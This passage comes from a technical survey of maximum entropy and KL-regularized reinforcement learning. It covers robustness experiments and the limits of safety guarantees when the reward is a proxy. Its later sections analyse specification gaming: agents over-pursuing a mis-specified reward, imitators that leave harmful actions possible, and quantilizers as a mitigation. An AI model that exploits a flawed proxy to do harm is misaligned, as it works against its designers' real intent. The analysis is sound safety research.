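This can happen by accident in control as inference, a common way of deriving maximum entropy methods. The derivation starts with trajectories generated by the reference policy and the nominal dynamics, then conditions on the agent having acted optimally. The probability of optimality given a trajectory with total reward R is proportional to exp(βR). Bayes' rule then gives each trajectory a new probability, proportional to its old probability times exp(βR), and the agent chooses its actions based on these new probabilities.

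A trajectory can have a high reward because of good actions or good luck. Exact conditioning makes both more likely. It gives the next state a probability proportional to P(s'|s,a) exp(βV(s')), so the agent plans as if it could control its luck. To avoid this, the designer fixes the transition probabilities at P and fits only the policy, which restores the ordinary maximum entropy objective with its average over next states. The two methods agree when the dynamics are deterministic, because each action then has only one possible next state.

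Optimism has its uses, as Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, show with a method that allows either sign. Their agent has a belief μ about which dynamics are the true ones. In the notation used here, the method first computes a value for each action and then a value for the state:

U(s,a) = −(1/θ) log E_μ[ exp(−θ E[r + γV(s')]) ],

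V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π0(a|s) exp(βU(s,a)).

The inner expectation averages over ordinary chance, and the outer one over the possible dynamics. A positive θ makes the agent pessimistic about the dynamics, and a negative θ makes it optimistic. If the agent knows the dynamics, θ has no effect. The temperature 1/β controls only the randomness of the actions.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with a goal worth +1, holes worth −1, and tiles that would push the agent in an unknown direction. Wide and narrow corridors led to the goal, some with unknown tiles and some without. At β = 3 the agent chose wide corridors, because its own random steps could drop it into a hole in a narrow one. At β = 11 it moved precisely enough to use the narrow ones. Whether it crossed the unknown tiles depended on the sign of θ. It avoided them at θ = 400 and crossed them at θ = −400. The more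 random agent was careful about its own mistakes, but it avoided the unknown tiles only when the designers also made it pessimistic.

In a second experiment, the agent updated its belief whenever it crossed an unknown tile. Optimism made it gather more data, and the effect faded as the agent learned the dynamics. Random actions also led to more exploration, but they kept hurting the agent's performance after it had nothing left to learn.

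### Entropy with an explicit set of dynamics

A designer who wants protection against errors in both the reward and the dynamics can keep the entropy term and add a set of possible dynamics. Mai and Jaillet, in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the theory in 2021. If the adversary chooses the dynamics separately for every state and action, the value of an action is

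Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over P' in the set of E_P'[V(s')],

and the best policy has the usual form, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Entropy smooths the choice among actions whose values are already pessimistic. Mai and Jaillet prove that repeated updates converge to the solution, and that the order in which the agent and the adversary move makes no difference to its value. When a single KL limit defines the set for each state and action, the extra computation grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

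To see how the objectives differ, suppose the agent chooses between the uncertain return in the example and an action that always returns 8.5, with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

| Objective | Value given to the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, with optimistic dynamics | 9.89 | 0.80 |
| Maximum entropy | 9.00 | 0.62 |
| Entropy, with a success probability of at least 0.8 | 8.00 | 0.38 |
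| Entropy, with the exponential objective at θ = 1 | 2.30 | 0.002 |

In the KL form, the combination covers both kinds of error at once. The reward theorem holds under any fixed dynamics, so it holds under every P' in the set. For every such P' and every reward error Δ in the robust set of the KL penalty,

J(π; P', r − Δ) ≥ min over P'' in the set of the regularized value of π under P''.

In the third row of the table this floor is 8.28, while the plain maximum entropy policy has a floor of 8.16 against the same errors. The difference is small because the two actions are close in value, but of the two methods, only the combined one maximizes the joint floor.

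*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) tested entropy regularization combined with a set of possible dynamics on simulated robots. It gave an existing algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), a set of three simulators. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, each simulator had a pole of a different length. The algorithm acted only in the nominal simulator, but at each update it computed the next state under all three and used the lowest of those states' values. The comparison algorithm had the same entropy regularization but no set of dynamics.

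In all nine tasks, the robust version did better under changes it had not seen in training. It also did better at turning a cube to a given orientation with a simulated hand of 20 actuated dimensions, especially when the cube was small. Removing the entropy term from the robust version usually made little difference, but keeping it was significantly better in one task, a running cheetah. Most of the gain in these experiments therefore came from the explicit set.

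Mankowitz and colleagues checked two other explanations on a pole-balancing task and a pendulum task. Training the non-robust version for three times as many episodes didn't help. Domain randomization over the same three simulators did worse than the robust version. On the pendulum, even randomizing over 100 simulators did not outperform the robust version.

The result depends on choosing a suitable training set. For the pendulum, the researchers tested arms of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. When they varied the longest arm in the training set, performance improved as it approached the test lengths. In each main experiment, they chose the kind of change and tested the program on other changes of the same kind, so the results do not show that a program trained for longer arms would also cope with a sticky joint.

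## What trained policies do when the task changes

Most experiments on maximum entropy policies change the dynamics in ways that the theorem on changed dynamics doesn't cover. The usual simulators for robot control are deterministic, so a heavier leg or a new obstacle puts the altered task outside the robust set, whatever the budget. The policies often still work, for reasons the theorem can't explain.

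### Heavier bodies, blocked routes and a moving hole

Eysenbach and Levine first compared soft actor-critic (SAC) with two methods designed for robustness, both of which train the policy against an adversary that perturbs its actions. They used three simulated walking or hopping robots and changed the robots' masses after training. They trained five policies per method and evaluated each for 30 episodes. At a high temperature, SAC did about as well as the other two methods or better.

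The purpose-built methods extend DDPG, an older learning algorithm than SAC, so SAC might have done better because of its algorithm rather than its entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine therefore gave these methods larger networks, a second value estimate like the one in SAC, or more exploration noise. None of these changes helped much overall, although one method with larger networks performed best of all on the hopper with large masses. The second value estimate generally made results worse, perhaps because it weakened the adversary. A more direct control is to run SAC at a temperature of 0.0001, which almost removes the entropy bonus without changing the algorithm. Eysenbach and Levine conclude from their experiments that only fairly high temperatures produce robust policies.

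Their other tests of changed dynamics were as follows.

| Task | Change after training | Temperatures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck to a target | Three 3 cm blocks across the direct route | 0.01 and 0.00001 | The high-temperature policy often goes around; the other almost always collides |
| Pressing a button | The button appears closer or further away | 10 and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | The high-temperature policy does better |
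| Pushing a puck to a target | A knock moves the puck in a random direction at step 20 | several | Only the highest temperature copes with large knocks |
| Inserting a peg in a hole | An optimizer moves the hole to the worst place within a set distance | none stated | Both policies succeed up to 1 cm; only the maximum entropy policy succeeds at 1.5 and 2 cm |
| Crossing a plane with costly regions | A new L-shaped obstacle | none stated | The maximum entropy policy often goes around; the ordinary one always collides |

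They used 100 evaluation episodes for each puck test and 10 for the button test, but don't say how many training runs they used for the tests in the table. The main text lists TD3, a successor of DDPG, as the ordinary algorithm for the obstacle and button tests, but according to the appendix, they ran the same SAC code at a very low temperature. This is the better comparison because only the temperature differs. The appendix also explains that they changed the policy's observations so that the button appeared to be elsewhere, without moving the button itself.

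None of these changes lies inside the certified set. The theorem also assumes training on the pessimistic reward, but these policies were trained on the ordinary one. For the obstacle, the argument about unaffected trajectories works better. A policy's success rate with the blocks in place is at least the fraction of its old trajectories that reached the target without crossing the blocked area. This bound depends on where the blocks are. Eysenbach and Levine put them roughly halfway along the direct route and started every episode from the same state. An adversary could have stopped many more of the routes by placing the blocks next to the target.

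In his blog post about the paper, Eysenbach suggests that a random policy can recover from a knocked puck because its own random actions disturb it during training, so it learns to recover. Having several routes doesn't explain this. Suppose a faulty motor adds 0.1 to every action, and the policy chooses its actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The theorem doesn't apply, because the next state that each action used to produce is now impossible after that action. But if the reward depends only on the states, we can average over the actions before comparing the two tasks. The policy's noise then makes the old and new distributions of the next state overlap, and the KL divergence between them is at most 0.1²/(2σ²) per step. With σ = 0.5 this limit is 0.02, and over 100 steps the direct KL bound falls to 14% of its original value. With σ = 0.1 the limit is 0.5 per step,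 and the bound falls almost to zero.

This argument works for noise from any source, so a designer could get the same protection by adding noise to the actions throughout ordinary training. The entropy bonus adds control over where the noise goes. In the test on the plane, the maximum entropy policy acted precisely while passing the penalized regions and more randomly afterwards. When Eysenbach and Levine added the same amount of noise everywhere to the ordinary policy, it could get around the new obstacle, but it also strayed into the penalized regions. However, they added this noise after training, so the policy could not adapt to it.

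The peg test is the most impressive of the five because an optimizer searched for the worst position of the hole. According to the blog post, the maximum entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials with the hole moved by up to 2 cm, while the ordinary policy almost never did. However, the optimizer was limited by a distance in centimetres rather than by the budget in the theorem. Random movement may also help simply by giving the policy many chances to get the peg in. An episode lasts up to 200 steps and ends as soon as the peg is in the hole, so a policy that jiggled the peg with only a 1.5% chance of success at each step would succeed in 95% of episodes.

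Only the test of changed rewards stays inside a certified set. Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC at temperature 1/5 with fictitious play and with an algorithm that trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, training five policies per method on four standard control tasks. SAC and the algorithm without the bonus both earned high ordinary rewards, but only SAC also earned a high worst-case reward.

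As in the 2019 test with five actions, the researchers took the worst-case reward from the theorem, so the result confirms that SAC solves the game but can't show that the game resembles a designer's mistakes. Their formula for it, r − log π, matches a temperature of 1/5 only if the rewards are first multiplied by five. A nearly deterministic policy does badly under this reward because its probability density is very high at the actions it takes.

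### Noise around one route, or several routes

Ashlag and colleagues repeated the blocked-puck test and got a different result for policy entropy. They trained policies using PPO with no entropy bonus, a bonus for random actions (policy entropy), or bonuses for both random actions and varied puck positions. They placed three blocks between the puck and the target. The policy with only the action bonus added noise around a single route, so the blocks usually stopped the puck. The policy with both bonuses used several routes and often got the puck past the blocks.

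The difference from the earlier result may come from the algorithm, although the blocks were also in different places in the two experiments. SAC's entropy bonus also applies to future states, whereas PPO's, in its usual form, rewards randomness only in the current decision. Whether maximum entropy training finds all the routes to a goal may therefore depend on how the algorithm applies the bonus, as well as on the task.

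Ashlag and colleagues ran their other tests on an empty 8 × 8 grid, where an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. They trained all three kinds of policy with A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO. For each bonus, they chose the largest weight that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. On both the grid and the puck task, they trained 25 policies of each kind and evaluated each policy for 200 episodes.

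| Change to the grid | Action entropy | State and action entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A wall six squares long in a random column | well below the state bonus | clearly the best |
| Seven blocked squares at random | better than no bonus, and slightly the best | better than no bonus |
| Goal moved to a random square | better than no bonus | better still, especially for distant goals |

The results fit the idea that action noise helps an agent get around small obstacles near its usual path, while a large wall requires a different path. They don't test the guarantees. The theorem on state entropy assumes that the adversary can't eliminate all visits to a state the policy used to visit, but a wall eliminates all visits to the cells it covers. The theorem's lower bound is also zero on this grid, because it contains the average logarithm of the reward and the reward is zero at every step before the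 goal.

Moving the goal changes only the reward and where episodes end. If we treat the 64 squares as the states, the change uses only 0.017 of the budget at β = 1, so it easily fits in the set. But the theorem's lower bound on the reward is useless here. An agent that takes the shortest route visits 15 squares and has an average reward of at most 0.07 per step, while its KL penalty for visiting so few squares is 1.45. The theorem therefore guarantees only that its average reward will be above some negative number, which is true of every policy on this grid.

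In an additional experiment, Ashlag and colleagues separated the effects of varied routes and random actions. They trained a policy with both bonuses, then for another 2 million steps with only the state bonus. Its actions became much less random, but the states it visited stayed as varied as before, and it coped with the blocked route about as well as the policy trained with both bonuses. Its robustness therefore did not come from random actions. Random actions had helped with training, though, since policies trained from the start with only the state bonus learned unreliably.

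A practical drawback of state entropy is that an algorithm has to estimate it from complete runs of the policy. Ashlag and colleagues kept the total at 32 runs per update and varied how many went into each estimate. When they used only a few runs per estimate, the state bonus could make the policy less robust than the action bonus did. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so a designer who tested only on that task would miss the problem.

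There are two proposed explanations. The first is that with n runs and D state variables, the error in estimating the variety of states visited shrinks like n^(−1/D), compared with n^(−1/2) for the return. But the puck experiment used only the puck's two coordinates, and for D = 2 the rates are the same, so the second explanation seems more important here. If the algorithm measures variety from a single run, the best strategy is to visit as many places as possible within that run. On a small grid, this means following the longest path to the goal every time, which is entirely predictable and easy to block.

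With enough runs, raising the weight on state entropy made the puck policy more robust up to a point, after which further increases made little difference. Ashlag and colleagues connect this plateau with their theorem that the set of covered reward errors approaches a limit as the temperature rises. The theorem is about reward errors, though, and the blocks changed the dynamics, so the similarity only suggests a connection.

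### Keeping away from states with few safe actions

A robot can keep a high return and still break something. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studied whether entropy helps a policy avoid forbidden states. They point out that this is a different kind of robustness from the one in the theorems. They measured how often a policy stayed safe when its actions were noisier than in training.

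In a state with k safe actions, a policy that takes only safe actions has an entropy of at most log k. In a grid with four moves, this limit is log 4 = 1.39 in the open but log 3 = 1.10 next to a cliff. States next to the cliff are therefore worth slightly less, and so are the states that lead to them. As a result, the policy stays away from the cliff, and it stays farther away at higher temperatures.

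Massiani and colleagues studied an agent on a grid where a fence kept it from stepping off a cliff and each step before it reached the target gave a reward of −1. At low temperatures the most likely path ran close to the cliff, and at higher temperatures the path took a wider detour. When they removed the reward and maximized entropy alone, the agent often headed for the corner furthest from danger instead of the target.

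Without the fence, the entropy bonus doesn't make the agent safe. An agent that falls off the cliff stays there, receives no further negative rewards and continues to collect the full entropy bonus, as it would at the target. Falling is then the quickest way to finish. The designer has to add a penalty for failure that grows with the temperature. If two actions are otherwise equally good, a penalty of 10 on one of them makes it 22,000 times less likely than the other at temperature 1, but only 2.7 times less likely at temperature 10.

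The stochastic policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of each fatal action as small as the designer wants. They also prove that above some finite penalty, always taking the stochastic policy's most likely action is completely safe in the original environment. The return guarantees don't apply to this deterministic policy.

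The researchers then trained SAC on two standard tasks at fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1, with 25 training runs at each temperature. In one task, a pendulum received a reward for leaning towards an angle of 40°, which its motor was too weak to hold, and a penalty of 90 for falling past 90°. In the other, a one-legged robot received its usual reward for hopping forward and a penalty of 500 for falling (300 according to the table of settings). They tested each policy for 100 episodes, using its most likely actions and adding uniform noise that was absent from training. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a failure.

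| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 93 | 31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 42 | 100 | 54 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 42 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 61 | 89 | 83 | 48 |

These gains are large, because the strongest noise in each task is as large as the strongest action the motors can take. However, at higher temperatures the pendulum stood more upright but received less reward, and the hopper moved more slowly. In some high-temperature runs the hopper stood still and received the part of its reward given for not falling. The hopper's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points at temperature 1 and the strongest noise.

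This noise also lies outside the certified set, because both simulators are deterministic. Practice with noise may explain much of the result. SAC trains a policy that adds noise to its own actions, and the researchers then replaced that noise with their own. If the two are similar in size, the test resembles training. Massiani and colleagues mention a textbook example in which an algorithm without an entropy bonus learns to stay away from a cliff because it occasionally takes random steps during training. The limit on entropy near danger and the practice with noise both push the policy away from danger, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

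### Tasks that need precise actions

The same preference for states with many acceptable actions becomes a weakness when the task requires precision. In the small example by Zhang and colleagues described in the introduction, the maximum entropy policy chose a bad state where any action was acceptable over a good state that required a precise action. They also prove that this can happen in any task with continuous actions.

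The proof inserts an extra state between a chosen state and each of its possible successors. In the extra state, one range of actions leads to the original successor and another ends the episode. By adjusting the widths of the two ranges and the reward for ending the episode, Zhang and colleagues can give the extra state any entropy-inclusive value. They can therefore make the maximum entropy policy choose any distribution over actions in the chosen state. An additional reward for continuing keeps the ordinary best policy and its performance unchanged. By doing this in every state, they can make the maximum entropy policy behave like the worst policy in the original task. More training doesn't help, because the objective itself favors this behavior. The extra states are tailored to the temperature, so the proof shows that this failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

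Zhang and colleagues trained SAC at temperature 0.2 and PPO without an entropy bonus on six tasks, with five runs each. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a line, and walking with a simulated four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-part arm, getting around a wall, and hopping.

When the policy controlled only a quadrotor's total thrust and forward tilt, SAC learned the task quickly. When it had to set the speeds of all four rotors, SAC always failed, while PPO still succeeded. Precision reduces entropy more when there are more controls. If each control has to stay within a tenth of its range, entropy falls by log 10 = 2.3 units per control. At temperature 0.2, this lowers the entropy bonus by 0.92 per step with two controls and 1.84 with four. Four rotors are also harder to control for other reasons, so this calculation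 explains only part of the difference.

Because PPO and SAC differ in much more than the entropy bonus, Zhang and colleagues modified SAC. Their version learns two sets of values, one that includes future entropy and one that doesn't. It uses the values without entropy in states where the two sets rank the sampled actions very differently. The researchers made the same change to soft Q-learning, another maximum entropy algorithm. The table shows average scores and standard deviations. Higher scores are better.

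| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, temperature tuned automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC with the switch | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with the switch | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

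The switch improved the average score of both algorithms on both precise tasks, which is good evidence that future entropy caused part of the failure. For the vehicle, however, SAC's improvement was smaller than the spread between runs, and with only five runs it could be partly luck. Automatic tuning helped with the vehicle but not with the quadrotor, probably because it changes the temperature everywhere and the tasks need precision only in some states. Zhang and colleagues don't propose the switch as a practical method, because comparing the two sets of values becomes unrealistic when there are many controls.

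The study also examined individual decisions. At one point the vehicle was about to leave the track, and only a small range of actions would have brought it back. Without entropy, the estimated values were highest for those actions. With entropy, they were higher for steering further off the track, where the policy could act more randomly. A similar distortion helped in the hopping task. SAC made the robot lean forward, which had a lower value without entropy than a stable pose at that stage of training, but led to better hopping later. This benefit came from exploration during training, not from robustness to a changed task.

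*Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the best entropy weight fell as the tasks became more complex. Following waypoints needed the highest weight, while imitating a reference motion needed a smaller one so that the policy would track the motion closely. To transfer policies from the simulator to the real robot, the researchers randomized motor gains and joint friction in training and added communication delays, rather than relying on entropy.

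None of these results contradicts the theorems, since nothing about the tasks changed after training.

### Noisy sensors and real robots

Neither theorem covers sensor noise, another common problem. The reward and the dynamics stay the same, but the policy receives the wrong input and takes actions meant for a different state. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on chaotic systems, in which small disturbances grow quickly. They used PPO to train ten policies at each of five temperature settings, then measured how much worse the policies performed when they added normally distributed noise to the observations. Policies trained with an entropy bonus were more robust to the noise.

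Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues look for the reason for this robustness in the neural network. Earlier researchers had found that an entropy bonus smooths the training problem and leads to "flat" solutions, where small changes to the network's parameters hardly affect performance. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured flatness with the Fisher information, which describes how strongly the action probabilities respond to changes in the parameters. They report that such measures help to predict how well a policy copes with noise. In their experiments the amount of action noise was the same in every state, so the policies couldn't have become robust by acting more precisely in some states than in others. If flatness is the cause, some of the benefit comes from how networks learn and would be absent from an exact solution of the same problem.

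*Effective Reinforcement Learning Control using Conservative Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) also tested plain SAC under changed dynamics, training a simulated cheetah for 300,000 steps and then suddenly increasing the friction while training continued. With 2.5 times the original friction, SAC became unstable and didn't return to its earlier performance. A version with an additional relative entropy term lost less performance and recovered faster. This experiment measures how well an algorithm adapts through further training rather than how well a finished policy copes with the change.

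The tests of *DR-SAC*, the version of SAC with an explicit set of possible dynamics, evaluate policies after training. It earned over 40% more reward than plain SAC in one task when the mass changed by 120%, and over 75% more in a pole-balancing task with strong noise. Both versions have an entropy bonus, so the difference comes from DR-SAC's added protection. Plain SAC was competitive with purpose-built robust methods in Eysenbach and Levine's test of changed masses, but those methods were built on an older algorithm. Plain SAC did clearly worse than a robust method built on SAC.

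There is less evidence from physical robots. In *The Open Ant* (2026), researchers trained many SAC policies for a four-legged robot in simulation and chose ten with speeds spread evenly between 13 and 23 cm/s. All ten walked in the right direction on the physical robot without further training, but their ranking changed, so the fastest policy in simulation could not be assumed to be the fastest on the real robot. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) cites an earlier study in which SAC's performance dropped on transfer.

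Moving from simulator to hardware changes friction, delays and sensor noise together, and nobody knows the real transition probabilities well enough to check whether they belong to a certified set. All ten policies in the ant experiment came from SAC, with no comparison group trained without the entropy bonus, so their success in walking doesn't show whether the bonus helped.

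## What the guarantee promises when the reward is a proxy

The theorem on rewards looks well suited to a designer who has only a proxy reward, because it gives an exact worst case and needs no change to the training algorithm. Brekelmans and colleagues see a use for it where a program learns its reward from demonstrations or human preferences, since uncertainty about the reward is then a reason to regularize the policy. But to conclude from a guaranteed minimum return that a policy is safe, the designer has to know several things about the task that the theorem doesn't supply.

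### What a safety claim needs

If the error term (1/β) log E_π0[ exp(βΔ) ] is at most ε in every state the trained policy visits, the policy's true return is at least its regularized value minus ε/(1 − γ). Designers who consider any return above some level m acceptable can call the policy safe when this lower bound is at least m. This requires bounding the error under the reference policy, which must itself be harmless.

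To find a bound on the error, they can sample actions from the reference policy and compare the proxy with their own judgement. But the average in the formula is exponential, so an error that appears in no sample can still dominate it. Suppose the designers draw 3,000 actions and find nothing wrong. They can be 95% confident that the reference takes bad actions at most 0.1% of the time. If the proxy could overrate such an action by 120, the price at β = 1 may still be as high as 113. To get the price below 1, they would have to show that the reference probability is below about 10⁻⁵², which no amount of sampling can do. At β = 0.1 the requirement is about one in 1.5 million, which is feasible in a fast simulator. (With heavy-tailed errors, the exponential average can be infinite at every temperature.)

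Without such samples, the best reason to believe the bound is that the reference policy is harmless. If it almost never does harm in any state, most hidden errors get little weight. But if it often does harm that the proxy ignores, each instance counts as an error, and the bound is weakened by at least the average error under the reference policy. The penalty then also pulls the trained policy towards the harmful behaviour.

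The acceptable level m is a floor on the average return, so a level that looks safe can still allow catastrophes. Suppose an ordinary run returns at most 10 and a catastrophe returns −100. A floor of 5 allows a catastrophe in up to 4.5% of runs. To limit catastrophes to one run in 1,000, the floor would have to be 9.89.

### One bad action among a thousand

An example is a single decision between 1,000 actions with a uniform reference. One action has a proxy reward of 20 and a true reward of −100. The other 999 have a proxy reward and a true reward of 0, so the proxy's only error is that it overstates the reward of the bad action by 120.

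| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad action | 99.9998% | 0.73% |
| Average proxy reward | 20.00 | 0.15 |
| Regularized value | 13.09 | 0.06 |
| Price of the error | 113.09 | 50.98 |
| Certified floor | −100.00 | −50.92 |
| True return | −100.00 | −0.73 |

At β = 1 the floor equals the true return, but that return is disastrous. At β = 0.1 the policy does little damage, but the floor is about 70 times worse than the true return. No designer would deploy a policy based on either floor.

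The looseness at β = 0.1 has a remedy. For a fixed policy, the inequality behind the floor holds with any positive number λ in place of β:

E_π[r'] ≥ E_π[r] − (1/λ) [ KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[ exp(λΔ) ] ].

With λ = 1/60, the floor for the β = 0.1 policy rises to −0.73, which is its true return. But the best λ depends on the size of the error, so the designers can find it only if they know roughly how wrong the proxy could be. At β = 1, no choice of λ helps, because the policy's true return is −100.

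Choosing uniformly at random earns −0.1 here, and the maximum entropy policy earns less than that at every finite temperature. The proxy ranks the bad action first, so training always makes that action more likely than it was under the reference policy. Regularization limits the damage from training on this proxy, but the policy would still do better without the training.

### Where a harmless reference could come from

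*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a paper on robot control, lists a uniform distribution and a learned policy among the usual reference policies in the KL-regularized objective. It also warns that this objective gives an agent only limited safety guarantees during training.

The plain entropy bonus makes the reference policy uniform, and nobody chose the uniform policy for its safety. A robot arm following it picks every joint's target angle at random. How often the arm knocks over a glass depends on where the glass stands and would have to be measured. An agent beside a cliff on a grid steps off with probability one quarter.

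For text, the uniform reference picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, any particular 20-token sentence has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. The output is almost always gibberish, which is probably harmless to a reader but less clearly harmless if a computer executes it as commands. A more serious problem is that the reference gives all sentences of the same length the same probability. A policy that always writes one particular 20-token sentence has a KL divergence of 216 from the reference, whether the sentence is a recipe for soup or for poison, so the penalty keeps the policy random but doesn't steer it away from harm.

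A uniform reference also depends on how the designers list the actions. If 10 of the 1,000 entries were slightly different versions of the same bad action, the policy at β = 0.1 would take that action 6.9% of the time instead of 0.73%.

A more promising reference is a policy trained to imitate people whom the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such an imitator doesn't, in general, keep an agent close to the people. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.001, so by the usual measure the imitation is excellent. Yet an agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the people. The reference in the thousand-action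 example could be such an imitator, and training at β = 1 would raise the action's probability from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved a result about new situations. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each explanation has a rival that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then predicts that the people will pursue the proxy reward. Until the event, the data fit both equally well. If the rival's program is 100 bits longer, it keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight, so an agent that switches to pursuing the proxy after the event has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 100 bits, or 69 nats, the unit used here. At β = 1 the resulting penalty is at most 69 units of reward over the agent's whole lifetime. An agent that gains one extra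 unit per step makes up for it within 69 steps.

More demonstrations barely help, because the event only has to be new and simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result applies to an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and it is alarming only if near-maximal proxy reward is harmful, which they assume based on earlier work. They propose a different imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. It would avoid the problem in theory, but it also requires too much computation to run exactly, and they couldn't test it.

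They don't blame the KL divergence itself. An alternative is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Limiting it to 0.01 would let the agent take a disastrous action 1% of the time, even if the reference policy were a perfect copy of people who never take it. The KL penalty for doing so would be infinite.

### Small risks over many steps

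A KL penalty never reduces the probability of an action to zero if the reference allows it. Suppose the proxy treats an irreversible action as no better or worse than 999 others. The policy then takes it with probability 0.1% at every step, at any temperature, and the chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

To keep this chance below 1%, the probability per step has to be below one in 100,000. A designer can achieve that by lowering the action's training reward by 4.6/β, which is 4.6 at β = 1 and 46 at β = 0.1, but only if they know about the action.

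Discounting hides much of this risk. If the action carries a penalty of 100 and ends the task, the expected undiscounted loss over 1,000 steps is 63. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted loss is only 9.1, because most of the accidents happen late. A floor on the discounted return can therefore look acceptable for a policy that will probably cause an accident.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019) count it as a strength that a random policy eventually tries everything. They imagine a cookie hidden in one of two jars. A policy that always opens the same jar may never find it. More generally, an agent without memory keeps trying until it finds the right behaviour, and its regret is the expected number of attempts. If p(i) is the probability that option i is the right one, the best policy chooses option i with probability proportional to √p(i). Maximum entropy training at β = 1 finds this policy when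 the reward is ½ log p(i).

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two jars, the best policy opens them 75% and 25% of the time and takes 1.6 attempts on average. An agent that remembered which jar it had opened would take only 1.1. Eysenbach and Levine's other example is a physician who tries one treatment after another while the patient keeps coming back. In both examples, a wrong choice leads to one more attempt. If a wrong treatment could kill the patient, a policy that is sure to try every treatment would also try that one.

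### Limiting how much likelier an action may become

The KL penalty limits the *average* log-ratio between the policy and the reference, so a policy can stay close on average and still make one rare action far more likely. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule that limits the *largest* ratio instead. A quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top share q of the reference policy's probability, and draws at random from what is left. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the central property, which is that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference:

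π(a) ≤ π0(a)/q.

If c(a) is the harm done by each action, and is never negative, then multiplying by c(a) and summing gives

E_π[c] ≤ (1/q) E_π0[c].

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that drawing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm as relying on the reference, and drawing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

In the thousand-action example, a 10% quantilizer takes the bad action 1% of the time and earns −1, slightly less than the maximum entropy policy earns at β = 0.1. But the quantilizer's result doesn't depend on how badly the proxy is wrong. If the bad action's proxy reward rises from 20 to 100, the maximum entropy policy takes it 96% of the time, while the quantilizer still takes it 1% of the time.

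The difference remains when both policies are equally far from the reference. A quantilizer has a KL divergence of log(1/q), so q = 37% gives a divergence of 1. This quantilizer can raise a reference probability of 0.1% to at most 0.27%, while another policy with the same divergence could raise it to 22%.

The floor is also easier to establish, because it requires only a bound on the ordinary average of the error. If the proxy never underrates an action and its average error under the reference is at most k, the quantilizer's true return is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. In the example k is 0.12, and the floor for the 10% quantilizer is 0.2 − 1.2 = −1, which is exactly its true return. The 3,000 clean samples, together with a limit of 120 on any single error, would support k = 0.12 with 95% confidence, although they provide almost no useful information about the exponential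 average at β = 1. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better floor when only k is known about the errors.

Without the condition on underrating, the guarantee is much weaker. If the proxy can also underrate actions by up to 10, the 10% quantilizer could lose 91 with the same average error of 0.12, because underrated actions elsewhere cancel the overrated ones in the average. Carey proves that if the proxy can overrate and underrate actions without limit, only pure imitation of the reference has a floor.

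To see what a quantilizer can gain, suppose that 50 of the harmless actions are truly worth 10 and the proxy rates them correctly.

| Share kept (q) | Probability of the bad action | Average proxy reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1% | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 2% | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 11.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 20.0 | −100.0 |

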